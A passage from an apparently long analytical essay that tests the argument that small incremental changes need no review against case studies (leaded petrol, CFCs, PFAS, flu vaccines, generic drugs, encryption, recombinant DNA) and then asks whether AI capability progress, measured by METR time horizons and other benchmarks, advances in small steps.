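Officials call the last two figures reference values. Each is the blood lead level that only 2.5% of young children exceed, which helps doctors find the children with the most lead. Reference values are not safety limits, and scientists know of no safe level. Because they are set from children's current lead levels, a routine update would double the reference value if every child's exposure doubled. So far the value has fallen, because average blood lead in children aged one to five fell from 15.2 µg/dL in the late 1970s to 0.83 in 2011–2016.

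*Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function* (Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues, 2005) pooled seven studies that followed 1,333 children from birth or infancy. It adjusted for the mother's IQ and education, the home environment and the child's birth weight. A rise in blood lead from 2.4 to 10 µg/dL was associated with a loss of 3.9 IQ points, a rise from 10 to 20 with a further 1.9, and a rise from 20 to 30 with a further 1.1. Each extra microgram seemed to do more damage at low levels than at high ones, and the researchers found no threshold. Other differences between families may explain part of the loss, and the estimates are least certain at the bottom of the range because only 103 of the children had always tested below 7.5 µg/dL. But the pattern is very hard to reconcile with Kehoe's threshold of 80 µg/dL.

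Losing a few IQ points makes little difference to one child, but the losses add up across a population. McFarland and colleagues estimated that leaded petrol had lowered the IQ of living Americans by about 824 million points in total, or roughly 2.6 points each, according to *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide*.

Leaded petrol failed all four conditions for safe small steps. The baseline lead level rose along with the pollution, and damage to a child's brain took years to detect and was permanent. Until the 1970s, no regulator was responsible for calculating the combined total of lead from petrol and all other sources. In 2021, Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars. Refiners could stop adding lead to petrol, but they could not remove the lead already in the soil. Chen and colleagues report that lead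 from old petrol still makes up 30% to 40% of the lead in London's airborne particles.

### CFCs and the ozone hole

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) looked much safer than lead. They were not flammable and hardly poisonous, and manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. They react with almost nothing near the ground, so they stay in the air for decades. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. Chlorine destroys ozone, the gas that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. The reactions don't use up the chlorine, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

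The stratosphere naturally contained about 0.6 parts per billion of chlorine. CFCs and similar compounds raised that to roughly 2 parts per billion by 1980 and about 3.5 in the late 1990s. The increase was smooth, and scientists expected a fairly smooth response. Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin (1985), in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*, noted that recent models predicted only small changes in total ozone for at least the next decade, but reported that spring ozone over Antarctica had already fallen considerably. By 1984 the ozone layer over the Halley research station was about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades, according to UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*.

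The British team could see the change because scientists had been monitoring ozone there since 1957–58, as the Australian Antarctic Program's *25th anniversary of the discovery of the ozone hole* notes. That record gave them the fixed baseline that Kehoe never had. A NASA satellite had recorded the low values too, but its software flagged them as suspect, and scientists were still checking them when the British paper came out.

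The models had left out what happens in extreme cold:

1. For most of the year, most of the chlorine in the stratosphere is locked up in compounds that do not attack ozone.
2. In the Antarctic winter, temperatures fall below about −78°C and thin clouds form. Reactions on the cloud particles turn the locked-up chlorine into chlorine gas. The particles also trap the nitrogen compounds that would otherwise lock it up again.
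3. Sunlight returns in spring and splits the gas into chlorine atoms, which attack ozone and form chlorine monoxide.
4. Pairs of chlorine monoxide molecules combine, and sunlight breaks them up to release chlorine again. Because this takes two molecules, doubling the amount of chlorine monoxide roughly quadruples the speed of the reaction.

Farman and colleagues suspected that the cold mattered but proposed a different reaction, and other researchers worked out the role of the clouds from 1986. The ozone loss had a physical tipping point, in the sense that modest further increases in chlorine caused much larger losses of ozone. Spring ozone had been dropping since the 1970s, so the tipping point was not a single moment. Someone who had checked only the effect of each year's extra chlorine up to 1975 would have found almost nothing to worry about.

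Governments restricted CFCs before they had full proof that the chemicals were destroying ozone. The United States banned them in most spray cans in 1978, before anyone had measured any ozone loss from them. That was a precautionary measure by Kapoor and Narayanan's definition. On 16 September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which at first required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Research aircraft were then still flying through the ozone hole, collecting what became the best evidence that chlorine was causing it.

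Early action worked partly because the 1974 warning named the chemicals, the reaction and the likely harm, so scientists knew what to test. The treaty also measured cuts against each country's use in 1986, required countries to report their production and trade, and made them review the rules regularly in light of new science. Countries used those reviews in 1990 and 1992 to turn the 50% cut into a phase-out by 1996 in richer countries. Only a few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could develop substitutes. If Molina and Rowland had been wrong, the world would have wasted some money on new refrigerants, but waiting for certainty would have done much more harm, because CFCs already in the air go on releasing chlorine for decades.

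Antarctic ozone is recovering slowly but measurably. The amount of ozone-depleting chemicals high above Antarctica peaked around 2000 and has since fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the hole appeared, according to the World Meteorological Organization's (WMO) *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. WMO expects Antarctic ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2066. Comparing one year with the last can be misleading. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992 (WMO, 2026), but the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, peaking at 10.5 million square miles on 18 September (ABC News, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026). NOAA (2026), the US atmospheric agency, attributed the greater loss to weather and considered the long-term recovery still on track.

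Before the Montreal Protocol, CFCs met only one of the four conditions, the fixed baseline. Feedback came late, the harm would take most of a century to reverse, and no country could control the total alone. The treaty gave countries a way to add up and limit emissions while the damage was still reversible.

Manufacturers replaced CFCs with close relatives. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons do less damage to ozone. Hydrofluorocarbons do almost none, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in 2016 to phase them down as well. Each replacement reduced the problem regulators had identified but introduced or kept another.

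### PFAS and the chemical next door

PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances) are a family of thousands of synthetic chemicals with very strong carbon-fluorine bonds. These bonds make PFAS useful in non-stick pans, waterproof clothing and firefighting foam. Because the bonds are so strong, PFAS or the fluorinated compounds they break down into can also stay in the environment almost indefinitely. For decades DuPont used a PFAS called PFOA to make Teflon.

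The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 treated existing and new chemicals differently. Companies could keep making about 62,000 chemicals already in use without testing them. Congress had made similar exceptions for old drugs and medical devices, and air pollution law made one for old plants until their owners rebuilt them. To restrict an existing chemical such as PFOA, the EPA had to show that it posed an unreasonable risk and choose the least burdensome remedy. In 1991 a federal appeals court applied that standard and threw out most of the agency's asbestos ban. The agency rarely used its power to restrict existing chemicals after that.

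A company that wanted to make a new chemical had to notify the EPA 90 days in advance, but it did not have to run safety tests first. Congress's auditing office reported in 2005 that only about 15% of these notices included health or safety test data. EPA scientists usually predicted a new chemical's effects from those of known chemicals with a similar structure. This is a reasonable way to sort many notices, and unlike substantial equivalence for medical devices, it can count against a product that resembles a harmful one. But it works only if scientists know enough about the similar chemicals. In 2005 DuPont agreed to a $16.5 million settlement over the EPA's allegations that it had failed to report information about PFOA's risks.

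In 2006 DuPont and seven other companies agreed with the EPA to phase out PFOA and related chemicals by 2015. DuPont replaced PFOA with a technology called GenX, a name that people now also use for its main chemical. PFOA has a chain of eight carbon atoms, and GenX has six, with an oxygen atom interrupting the chain. The EPA noticed the resemblance, and in a 2009 order it predicted that GenX might persist in the environment, accumulate in the body and be toxic. It let DuPont go ahead on condition that the company tested the chemical further and captured or destroyed 99% of what would otherwise escape during manufacture.

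The order did not cover GenX produced as a by-product of other processes. DuPont's plant near Fayetteville, North Carolina, had been discharging by-product GenX into the Cape Fear River since about 1980. Researchers reported in 2016 that river water entering a treatment plant downstream contained an average of 631 parts per trillion of GenX, and that the treatment did not remove it. Most local people learned of this from a newspaper in June 2017.

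The health evidence is much stronger for PFOA. Three epidemiologists, appointed under a legal settlement, used data from about 69,000 people who had drunk contaminated water near DuPont's West Virginia plant. By 2012 they had found probable links to kidney cancer, testicular cancer, thyroid disease, ulcerative colitis, high cholesterol and high blood pressure in pregnancy. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classified PFOA as carcinogenic to humans in 2023.

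Most of the evidence on GenX comes from rodents, in which it damages the liver. In 2021 the EPA set a safe daily dose of 3 nanograms per kilogram of body weight, stricter than the 20 nanograms it had set for PFOA in 2016. It has since lowered the PFOA figure far below both, so the stricter dose does not show that GenX is worse. GenX appears to leave the body faster than PFOA. After releases from the plant had fallen, researchers tested the blood of residents downstream in Wilmington and found older PFAS in nearly everyone but no measurable GenX. GenX may well be an improvement, but the people drinking it had no way of knowing that.

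Congress reformed the law in 2016. The EPA must now rule on the safety of each new chemical before a company can make it, and can order tests more easily. It must also evaluate existing chemicals, judging their risk without regard to cost, and no longer has to choose the least burdensome remedy. The EPA had to have at least 20 evaluations of high-priority chemicals under way by the end of 2019. About 40,000 chemicals were in active use. At a rate of 20 every three years, evaluating them all would take 6,000 years. Most will never need a full evaluation, but the original exemption for existing chemicals still matters a great deal.

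Replacing one PFAS with another fails most of the four conditions if regulators consider each chemical separately. They compare the new chemical with its closest relative, whose own effects may take decades to appear. Some of the harm is reversible, since average PFOA levels in Americans' blood fell by more than 70% between 1999 and 2018, but groundwater can stay contaminated for generations. If each chemical has its own limit, the total amount of PFAS allowed can also rise whenever companies introduce another one.

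Many scientists want governments to regulate PFAS as a class. They argue that persistence alone is reason enough, because a chemical that hardly breaks down will accumulate as long as companies release it, and people won't be able to remove it if it later proves harmful. Testing thousands of chemicals individually would also take far longer than designing new ones.

Manufacturers and some toxicologists reply that chemists defined PFAS by structure, not by danger. The class includes gases, liquids, solid plastics and, on some definitions, medicines. PFOA stays in the human body for years, while some other PFAS leave within days. The molecules of plastics such as Teflon are too large to enter cells, and surgeons implant devices made from them. Chipmakers and other industries lack ready substitutes for some uses. These are good objections to banning all PFAS immediately, but weaker objections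 to controlling emissions from the whole class, since factories have used both PFOA and GenX to make those same plastics. One possible compromise is to follow the Montreal Protocol, which restricted CFCs as a group but allowed temporary exemptions for essential uses such as asthma inhalers.

By 2026 governments had taken different approaches to PFAS. The EPA set the first national drinking-water limits for them in 2024, including 4 parts per trillion for PFOA and 10 for GenX. A year later it said it would keep the limits for PFOA and a similar older chemical, PFOS, but give water suppliers until 2031 to comply. It also said it would rescind the limit for GenX. France banned PFAS in most clothing, cosmetics and ski wax from January 2026. Minnesota plans to ban them in 2032 from all products except where their use is unavoidable. In 2023 five countries proposed that the European Union restrict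 about 10,000 PFAS, and the EU's chemicals agency aimed to finish evaluating the proposal by the end of 2026.

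## When has the continuity argument been right?

Metal hips, AIG's swaps and leaded petrol are well known because they ended badly. Looking only at such cases, which is called selecting on the outcome, can't show how often the continuity argument fails. That would also require a list of the small changes that did no harm, and nobody keeps one.

### What a list of disasters leaves out

Suppose companies make 10,000 small changes to their products, defend each one as too slight to need review, and 20 of the changes cause disasters. Someone who studies only the disasters will find that companies made the continuity argument before every one, even though it was right for 99.8% of the changes. Disasters alone can't test the four conditions for safe small steps either. If 18 of the 20 harmful changes failed several of the conditions, but 90% of the harmless changes did too, the conditions don't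 help tell the two groups apart.

In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes retested three admired studies of comparative politics on cases chosen without regard to outcome, and reached a different conclusion each time. For example, scholars who had studied South Korea, Taiwan and a few other fast-growing economies thought that suppressing trade unions helped poor countries grow. Geddes found hardly any link between the two across a wider set of developing countries.

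Knowing the outcome also changes how people judge a single case. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked people to read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimate the chances of four outcomes. Those he told that a particular outcome had happened rated it as more likely, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know. The 1926 warning about lead building up in the body seems obvious now partly because it came true.

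A fair sample would start from a complete list, such as every change to a licensed drug that regulators accepted in one year. Researchers would draw cases at random, ask people who did not know the results to rate each case on the four conditions, and wait long enough for slow harms to appear. The sample would have to be large, because if 2 changes in 1,000 end in disaster, a random 500 will contain only one disaster on average. The nine-year study of medical device recalls comes closest among the cases so far, but it did not rate devices on the four conditions or similar ones.

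Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, looked for cases where governments had acted against a danger that turned out not to exist. They collected 88 alleged examples and accepted only four as false alarms. In about a third of the 88 the risk was real, and in another third the science was still unsettled. They concluded that fear of false alarms is misplaced, which seems too strong. Their list came largely from a few writers who thought regulators overreacted, so it was not a random sample. They also counted a case only if later evidence showed with high confidence that the suspected risk did not exist, so a rule that cost a billion dollars and prevented one minor injury would not have counted.

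One of the four cases shows that a false alarm can kill people. In 1976 a new swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, but others thought it would then take too long to distribute. The epidemic never came, but about 40 million people received the vaccine and some died as a result.

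### A new flu vaccine every year

Ordinary flu vaccines are probably the best case for the continuity argument. Because the virus keeps changing, manufacturers replace some of the strains in their vaccines most years, without repeating the large trials that got them licensed. Weir and Gruber (2016), in *An overview of the regulation of influenza vaccines in the United States*, explain that a manufacturer asks the FDA to approve the new version as a supplement to its existing licence. Manufacturers need no clinical data on the new strain for vaccines made from killed virus or purified protein, but they must test live, weakened vaccines in about 300 adults to check that the new strain is weak enough. The FDA also tests the virus that manufacturers grow and the strength of the vaccine, and it must release each batch before sale.

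The timetable leaves little time for anything more. Experts choose the strains in February or March, and production takes about six months. For the 2026–27 season, the World Health Organization recommended changing all three strains, according to the FDA's *Recommendations for the Strain Composition of Influenza Virus Vaccines* (2026). The FDA approved the new formula of one vaccine, Flucelvax, twelve weeks after receiving the request (FDA, 2026).

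European regulators used to require a small trial of each new version of the flu vaccine. The European Medicines Agency dropped the requirement in its *Explanatory note on the withdrawal of the Note for guidance on harmonisation* (2014) because such trials revealed too little, and because years of use in millions of people suggested that the yearly changes were unlikely to alter safety much. The agency told manufacturers to monitor side effects more closely instead. This was sensible, because if a vaccine causes seizures in 1 child in 200, there is a 61% chance that none will occur in a trial of 100 children.

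In 2010, Australian children received a vaccine with roughly that seizure rate. *The manufacturing process should remain the focus for severe febrile reactions* (Li‐Kim‐Moy and Booy, 2015) reports that CSL's Fluvax caused 5 to 7 fever-related seizures per 1,000 doses in children under five. Officials suspended seasonal flu vaccination for young children on 23 April, within weeks of the season's start.

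According to the TGA, Australia's medicines regulator, CSL's researchers blamed the new strains, which provoked an unusually strong immune response when processed by the company's standard method. Li‐Kim‐Moy and Booy put more weight on the method. In two earlier trials without the new strains, up to 39.5% and 28.6% of the youngest children developed a fever after CSL's vaccine, compared with a typical 6% to 8% for other manufacturers' vaccines. If Li‐Kim‐Moy and Booy are right, comparing Fluvax with the previous year's Fluvax hid a problem that a comparison with rival vaccines might have revealed.

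Regulators limit what counts as a "strain change". Vaccines against flu subtypes that have not recently circulated in people, such as H5N1 bird flu, need their own trials because the usual dose may not protect. FDA guidance encourages manufacturers to license a prototype against such a subtype in advance, so that a pandemic version can later count as a strain change. Vaccines that use a new technology also need their own trials. CIDRAP's *The FDA refused to review a flu vaccine, contrary to evidence* reports that Moderna tested its mRNA flu vaccine in a trial of 40,805 adults. The FDA at first declined to consider the application, but approved the vaccine in 2026.

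But the lighter route is so valuable that it can influence other decisions. *Challenges in regulating influenza vaccines for children* describes how the FDA approved CSL's seasonal vaccine for American children in 2009 without waiting for the results of a study. One reason was that CSL's vaccine against that year's pandemic could then be approved for children as a strain change.

In November 2025 Vinay Prasad, then the FDA's top vaccine official, called the yearly system an "evidence-based catastrophe of low quality evidence" in a memo to staff, according to NOTUS's *FDA’s Vaccine Upheaval Has Pharma Worried About the Flu Shot*. Experts quoted in CIDRAP's *FDA official proposes ‘impossible’ standards for vaccine testing* replied that results from a full trial of each year's vaccine would arrive years after the season had ended. In March 2026 the FDA still expected manufacturers to use the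 usual route. Prasad's complaint is stronger about the vaccines' benefits. Weir and Gruber put their effectiveness at about 60% in years when they match the virus well, and much lower when they don't. The continuity argument can support a belief that this year's vaccine is about as safe as last year's, but it doesn't show that last year's worked well.

### Generic drugs and the test of sameness

A generic drug has the same active ingredient as a brand-name drug, and its manufacturer does not have to repeat the original trials. It must instead show bioequivalence, which means that the body absorbs the same amount of the drug at the same speed. For an ordinary tablet, the test usually works like this:

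1. Healthy volunteers take one dose of the generic and, on another day, one dose of the original.
2. Researchers take blood samples and measure the highest concentration of the drug and the total exposure over time.
3. For each measure, they calculate the average ratio of the generic to the original. They also calculate a 90% confidence interval, a range around the average that allows for chance.
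4. The generic passes if the whole interval lies between 80% and 125%. (The upper limit is 1 divided by 0.8, so it makes no difference which drug the researchers divide by which.)

The whole interval has to fit within the limits, so the average must usually be much closer to 100% than people think when they take the rule to mean that a generic can be 20% weaker than the original, as they often do. For example, a generic with an average of 95% and an interval from 88% to 103% passes, while one with an average of 85% and an interval from 78% to 93% fails. A study with too few volunteers also tends to fail, because its interval is wide. The manufacturer therefore has to prove that the change is small, whereas people who make the continuity argument usually just assume it.

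*Comparing generic and innovator drugs* (2009) reviewed 12 years of these tests. Across 2,070 studies, the average difference between generic and original was 4.35% for the highest concentration and 3.56% for total exposure, according to GaBI Online's *FDA compared generic and innovator drugs*. The review covered only generics that the FDA had approved, which had to be fairly similar to the originals, but they were much closer than the limits required. In 2008 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues also reviewed trials of heart drugs and found no evidence that the brand-name versions worked better for patients.

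If regulators compared each generic with the one before instead of with the original, and each delivered 5% less of the drug than the one before, the tenth would deliver about 60% of the original amount.

Regulators adopted this test after manufacturers had made small changes without it. BEBAC's *A Short History of Bioequivalence* recounts that one manufacturer of phenytoin, an epilepsy drug, replaced an inactive filler with lactose, and patients were poisoned. In 1969 an academic showed FDA officials how to compare versions of a drug, but the agency's leaders did not believe there was a problem. Similar reasoning failed again in 2006, when the FDA approved a 300-milligram generic of the antidepressant bupropion based on tests of the 150-milligram tablet. Patients complained that it did not work properly. The FDA eventually tested the larger tablet itself and announced in 2012 that it was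 not equivalent to the brand-name drug.

### Encryption as a weapon

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the US government treated strong encryption software as a munition, and companies needed a licence to export it. They could usually export products with 40-bit keys, of which there are about a trillion. In 1995 a French researcher took eight days to break a message protected by the export version of Netscape's web browser, using a network of ordinary computers.

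The government also began a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software, and proposed that products include a back door for officials, as Kapoor and Narayanan recall in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Companies and civil liberties groups opposed the controls in court and in Congress. In 1996 President Clinton took most commercial encryption off the munitions list, and in 2000 the government dropped most of the remaining licensing requirements.

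Opponents of the controls made a case closer to the argument that existing law already covers the next step, since fraud and terrorism remain crimes however well the criminals hide their messages. They did not need to claim that stronger encryption was a small change. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so going from 40 bits to 128 multiplies that number by about 3 × 10^26.

They were probably right, although some of the harm that officials feared did occur. Criminals do communicate in ways the police can't read, and ransomware gangs use strong encryption to lock their victims' files. But the controls could hardly have prevented this, because programmers in other countries could write the same software from published mathematics. Banks and shops also needed encryption to do business online. In 2015 researchers found that the controls had left a weakness behind, because attackers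 could trick many websites into using the old export-grade keys.

### Recombinant DNA, where strict rules came first

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria. Some worried that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In 1974 leading researchers asked their colleagues to pause certain experiments, and in February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California to discuss precautions. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued guidelines for the work it paid for. The guidelines banned some experiments and assigned each of the rest to one of four levels of laboratory containment.

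NIH researchers then tested these fears by putting DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into laboratory bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. Other studies suggested that the standard laboratory strain survived poorly in the human gut. The NIH relaxed its guidelines in 1978 and several times afterwards, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed little more than ordinary precautions.

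Supporters of the continuity argument can cite the 1970s fears about recombinant DNA as a false alarm. Nature and plant breeders had always mixed genes, the feared epidemic never came, and the rules slowed useful research. In 1978 a Harvard team had to take its work on the human insulin gene to a high-security laboratory in England. Supporters of strict rules can reply that nobody knew in 1975 how large the risk was, and that the rules gave scientists time to find out.

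The clean safety record can't settle this, because it would be clean whether the research was harmless or just well contained. The mouse experiments are better evidence, and they suggest that the risk had been small all along. But scientists did those experiments because they had taken the risk seriously. Congress also considered writing the rules into law but didn't, so the NIH could relax its own guidelines as results came in, and patients still had insulin from modified bacteria by 1982. Starting with strict rules might have done much more harm if every change had required a new law.

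### What too much review costs

In 1962 Congress required drug companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe, and ended the rule that approved drugs automatically after 60 days. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs had fallen from about 40 a year to about 16. He thought patients had lost more from having fewer new drugs than they had saved by avoiding useless ones, and estimated the net loss as equal to a 5% to 10% tax on medicines.

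Thomas McGuire, Richard Nelson and Thomas Spavins challenged Peltzman's analysis in 1975. One difficulty is that he inferred the value of drugs from how much people bought, while supporters of the law believed that doctors and patients often couldn't tell which drugs worked. The FDA later reviewed drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 and found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, so some of the missing drugs were probably no loss. The number of new drugs had also begun to fall before 1962. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas reported in 1978 that new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. That leaves roughly a twofold decline for the stricter American rules to explain, which is still a large effect.

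Later evidence separates the harm done by slow reviews from the harm done by high standards. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers, and approvals became much faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that earlier access to drugs had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most 56,000. Patients had therefore been losing many years of life to a shortage of staff, which did nothing to make them safer.

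The rules for copying existing drugs are the clearest example of a trigger set too low. After 1962 a company that wanted to copy a newer drug generally had to prove that it was safe and effective, even though the original manufacturer had already done so. By 1984 about 150 drugs had no generic competitor even though their patents had expired. Congress then let companies submit bioequivalence tests instead of repeating the trials. Generics have since grown from about a fifth of American prescriptions to about nine in ten.

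### Do the four conditions explain the difference?

| | Fixed baseline | Feedback before the next step | Reversible harm | Someone adds up the steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu vaccines | Partly: the production method stays the same, but the strains change | Yes, for common side effects | Partly: officials can stop using a vaccine | Yes |
| Generic drugs | Yes, the original drug | Usually, though bupropion took six years | Mostly: patients can switch back | Yes |
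| Recombinant DNA | Yes, the 1976 guidelines | Yes, from experiments | No, if a dangerous organism had spread | Yes, for research the NIH funded |
| Encryption | No | Little | No, once people had the software | No |

Flu vaccines and generic drugs meet these conditions much better than metal hips or leaded petrol do. Recombinant DNA fails on reversibility, but containment partly made up for this by reducing the chance of an escape while scientists studied the risk. The banks' securities affiliates also fit the pattern, since they met the conditions fairly well and probably did little to cause the 2008 crisis. But anyone who rates these cases already knows how they ended, and writers on regulation chose most of them because they make good examples. No one has yet tested the conditions on a random sample of cases.

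Encryption meets almost none of the four conditions, but removing the controls on it still seems to have been the right decision. The conditions concern how well people can catch and correct a mistake. They leave out how much good the technology does and whether a rule could stop the harm. Strong encryption protected far more people than it endangered, and the United States could not have kept it from the rest of the world.

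## Does AI progress actually come in small steps?

The first premise of the continuity argument is that the next model will differ only slightly from the current one. Whether that is true depends on whether one compares the inputs to AI (mainly computing power and researchers' work), models' test scores, or their effects once people use them. Each can change smoothly or abruptly, and a smooth change in one can cause an abrupt change in another.

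Inputs have grown the most smoothly, at least across the industry as a whole. For more than a decade, developers have increased the compute used in the largest training runs roughly four- to fivefold a year. But a single company trains a much bigger model only occasionally, so its own inputs rise in steps.

### How fast test scores rise

The best-known measure of capability comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It calls the measure a time horizon and calculates it as follows:

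1. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take.
2. It has an AI model attempt each task several times.
3. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time people needed.
4. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%.

A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, and the model usually finishes them much faster than a person would. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that the people timed were new to each task. An employee who already knew the software would often be quicker.

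The best public models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 they had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase every year. Between 2019 and 2025 the doubling time was closer to seven months, or a little over threefold a year.

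Individual steps are harder to measure than the trend. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its estimated horizon was 12 hours, up from about five. But Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model. It might have been hardly better than Opus 4.5 or more than ten times better. In January Cotra had predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, and by March she thought this was much too low. The November figure was close to her original prediction, though METR had changed the tasks by then.

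The trend holds up well when other people recalculate it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete tasks and found that the doubling time never moved by more than 10%, though the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that equal multiples are not equally hard for AI, with the tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

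Fithian's result points to a deeper problem with premise 1. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI has equal steps the way a thermometer does, so we can't tell from a score whether a new model is a big leap or a small increment. Time horizons rise in a nearly straight line on a chart where each gridline is double the last. On an ordinary chart the same figures curve sharply upwards, because each doubling adds twice as many hours as the one before. People may therefore be looking at the same data when they disagree about whether AI is advancing in small steps or exploding.

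Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a speed-up in this index and three other measures by fitting curves to earlier results and checking how well they predicted later ones. Progress had sped up on the index, METR's time horizons and a combined mathematics score. Two separate trends fit these three measures best, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models scored higher as soon as they appeared in 2024 and then improved two to three times as fast as older models had.

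The fourth measure, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems with five attempts and no outside tools, showed no speed-up. The other three mostly cover programming and mathematics. Developers can train models very heavily in these fields because a computer can check the answers, so progress may not have sped up as much elsewhere.

A change in method can therefore alter the trend, but larger training runs have often produced no visible jump. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen good reasons to expect a leap in 2025 because companies were greatly expanding several kinds of training. In August he concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than before, but without very large jumps. So premise 1 has been roughly right about measured capability from one release to the next, with an exception in 2024 and perhaps another in April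 2026.

### Sudden abilities and smooth scores

Researchers disagreed about sudden jumps in AI ability before anyone measured time horizons. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lacked it and larger models had it, so nobody could have predicted it just by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In one of their examples, three-digit addition, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 got nearly every sum wrong until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and then accuracy rose sharply.

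Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that much of the suddenness came from the scoring. If a sum counts only as right or wrong, a model gets no credit for having most of the digits right. When they gave partial credit, the same models' scores improved smoothly. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing.

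Later work supports parts of both positions. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that on some tasks models did no better than guessing until their general skill at predicting text passed a certain level, even when graded with partial credit. In the same year, Charlie Snell and colleagues gave smaller models extra training on a task and found that they could sometimes use the results to predict when an ability would appear in models with up to four times the compute. This gives some warning, but only of abilities that researchers already know to look for.

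Schaeffer and colleagues were right about the tests, but their result is less reassuring about consequences, because many real tasks are all-or-nothing too. Nobody gets partial credit for a password with one wrong character. Suppose an AI system has to complete 100 steps in a row, and any mistake ruins the whole task:

| Reliability at each step | Chance of completing all 100 |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% |
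| 98% | 13% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.5% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

If a task has 100 steps and every step must succeed, raising a system's success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% raises its chance of completing the task from about 37% to about 90%. The longest task it can complete half the time grows from about 69 steps to about 690. The same improvement would look trivial on a test of single steps. This may be one reason why time horizons keep doubling while scores on short tasks have little room left to rise.

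Real tasks are less tidy, because AI systems often notice and correct their mistakes, and the mistakes aren't spread randomly across steps. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every step had carried the same small risk, its results would have been mixed on nearly all of them. Some tasks probably contain one step that a model can't do, and success then comes abruptly when a later model can do it.

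People who can retry a task can use a much less reliable model. If each attempt has a 37% chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 99% chance of at least one success. An attacker who loses little by failing can therefore use a model well before a business would trust it with work of the same length.

### Was Mythos a jump?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, but decided not to release it to the public. Instead, the company gave access to a limited group of companies and other organisations that maintain important software, so they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in its first weeks, and that defenders then had more trouble repairing flaws than finding them.

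Mythos Preview could also often turn a flaw into an attack, which fuzzers leave to a skilled person. Anthropic had earlier asked Opus 4.6 to write working attacks on flaws in the Firefox browser, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The UK's AI Security Institute tested both models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished, while Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished in 3 of 10 attempts. The rise in the average looks gradual, but an attacker takes over the network only by completing all 32 steps.

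The jump was smaller on general tests. Anthropic keeps its own version of Epoch's index, on which its best models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above that trend, so it arrived roughly five months early. Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, was only one point above the old trend. The most likely explanation is that Mythos Preview was larger than the Opus models. Anthropic has not published its training compute, but a rough outside guess of 10^27 FLOP would put it on the industry's long-run trend. Time horizons can't settle the question, because METR could say only that the model's horizon was at least 16 hours, which is well inside the range it had given for Opus 4.6.

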